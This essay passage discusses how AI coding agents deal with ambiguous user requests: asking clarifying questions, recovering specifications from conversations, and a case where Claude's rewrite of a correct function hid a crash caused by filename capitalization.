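Many developers would say this ambiguity matters little in everyday work, because an agent can search the existing code, keep notes on what a user wanted last time and ask about the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 and its predecessor mostly explored the code first, then asked about what was missing from it. Qwen 3 Coder, which asked before looking, needed about 50% more questions than Claude Sonnet 4 to learn roughly as much. If an agent had a good memory, a shop owner would have to explain her sorting rules to it only once.

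A developer's conversation with a model is also a record of what the developer wants. *AfterVibe* (2026) describes a system that recovers a specification from this conversation and accepts it if a model can use it to write code that behaves like the original. This check is practical, but it compares the specification with the program, so it won't catch a misunderstanding that is already in the program. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that developers make fewer mistakes on test problems when a system helps them turn what they want into checkable statements as they work. It still calls the gap between what users want and what programs do the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code.

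The experiments mostly support the optimists. In one test of software agents, asking users questions recovered about three-quarters of the performance lost to ambiguous requests, and the newest models seldom mistranslate textbook mathematics. But the simulated users in the agent test always had the full description and answered at once. Real users are slower, and some don't know what they want until they see a program that does something else.

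Some of the context is in neither the conversation nor the code. Trail of Bits describes a developer whose copy of the firm's plagiarism detector kept crashing. Claude blamed a complicated function and rewrote it. This stopped the crash, but the detector then found nothing and its tests failed. The original function had been fine. The developer's files included two whose names differed only in capitalization, and a Mac normally treats such names as the same. Because the rewrite removed the symptom the developer had reported, only someone who checked the files or ran the tests would have found out that it was wrong.

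A human programmer with the same report might have made the same mistake, because neither the report nor the code contained the information needed to avoid it. Most programming tasks begin with a few sentences from a person who has left something out. An agent that repairs a real fault from a written report has to interpret English as well as write code, so its success is evidence that models can handle ordinary language, at least where the surrounding code and tests supply much of the context.
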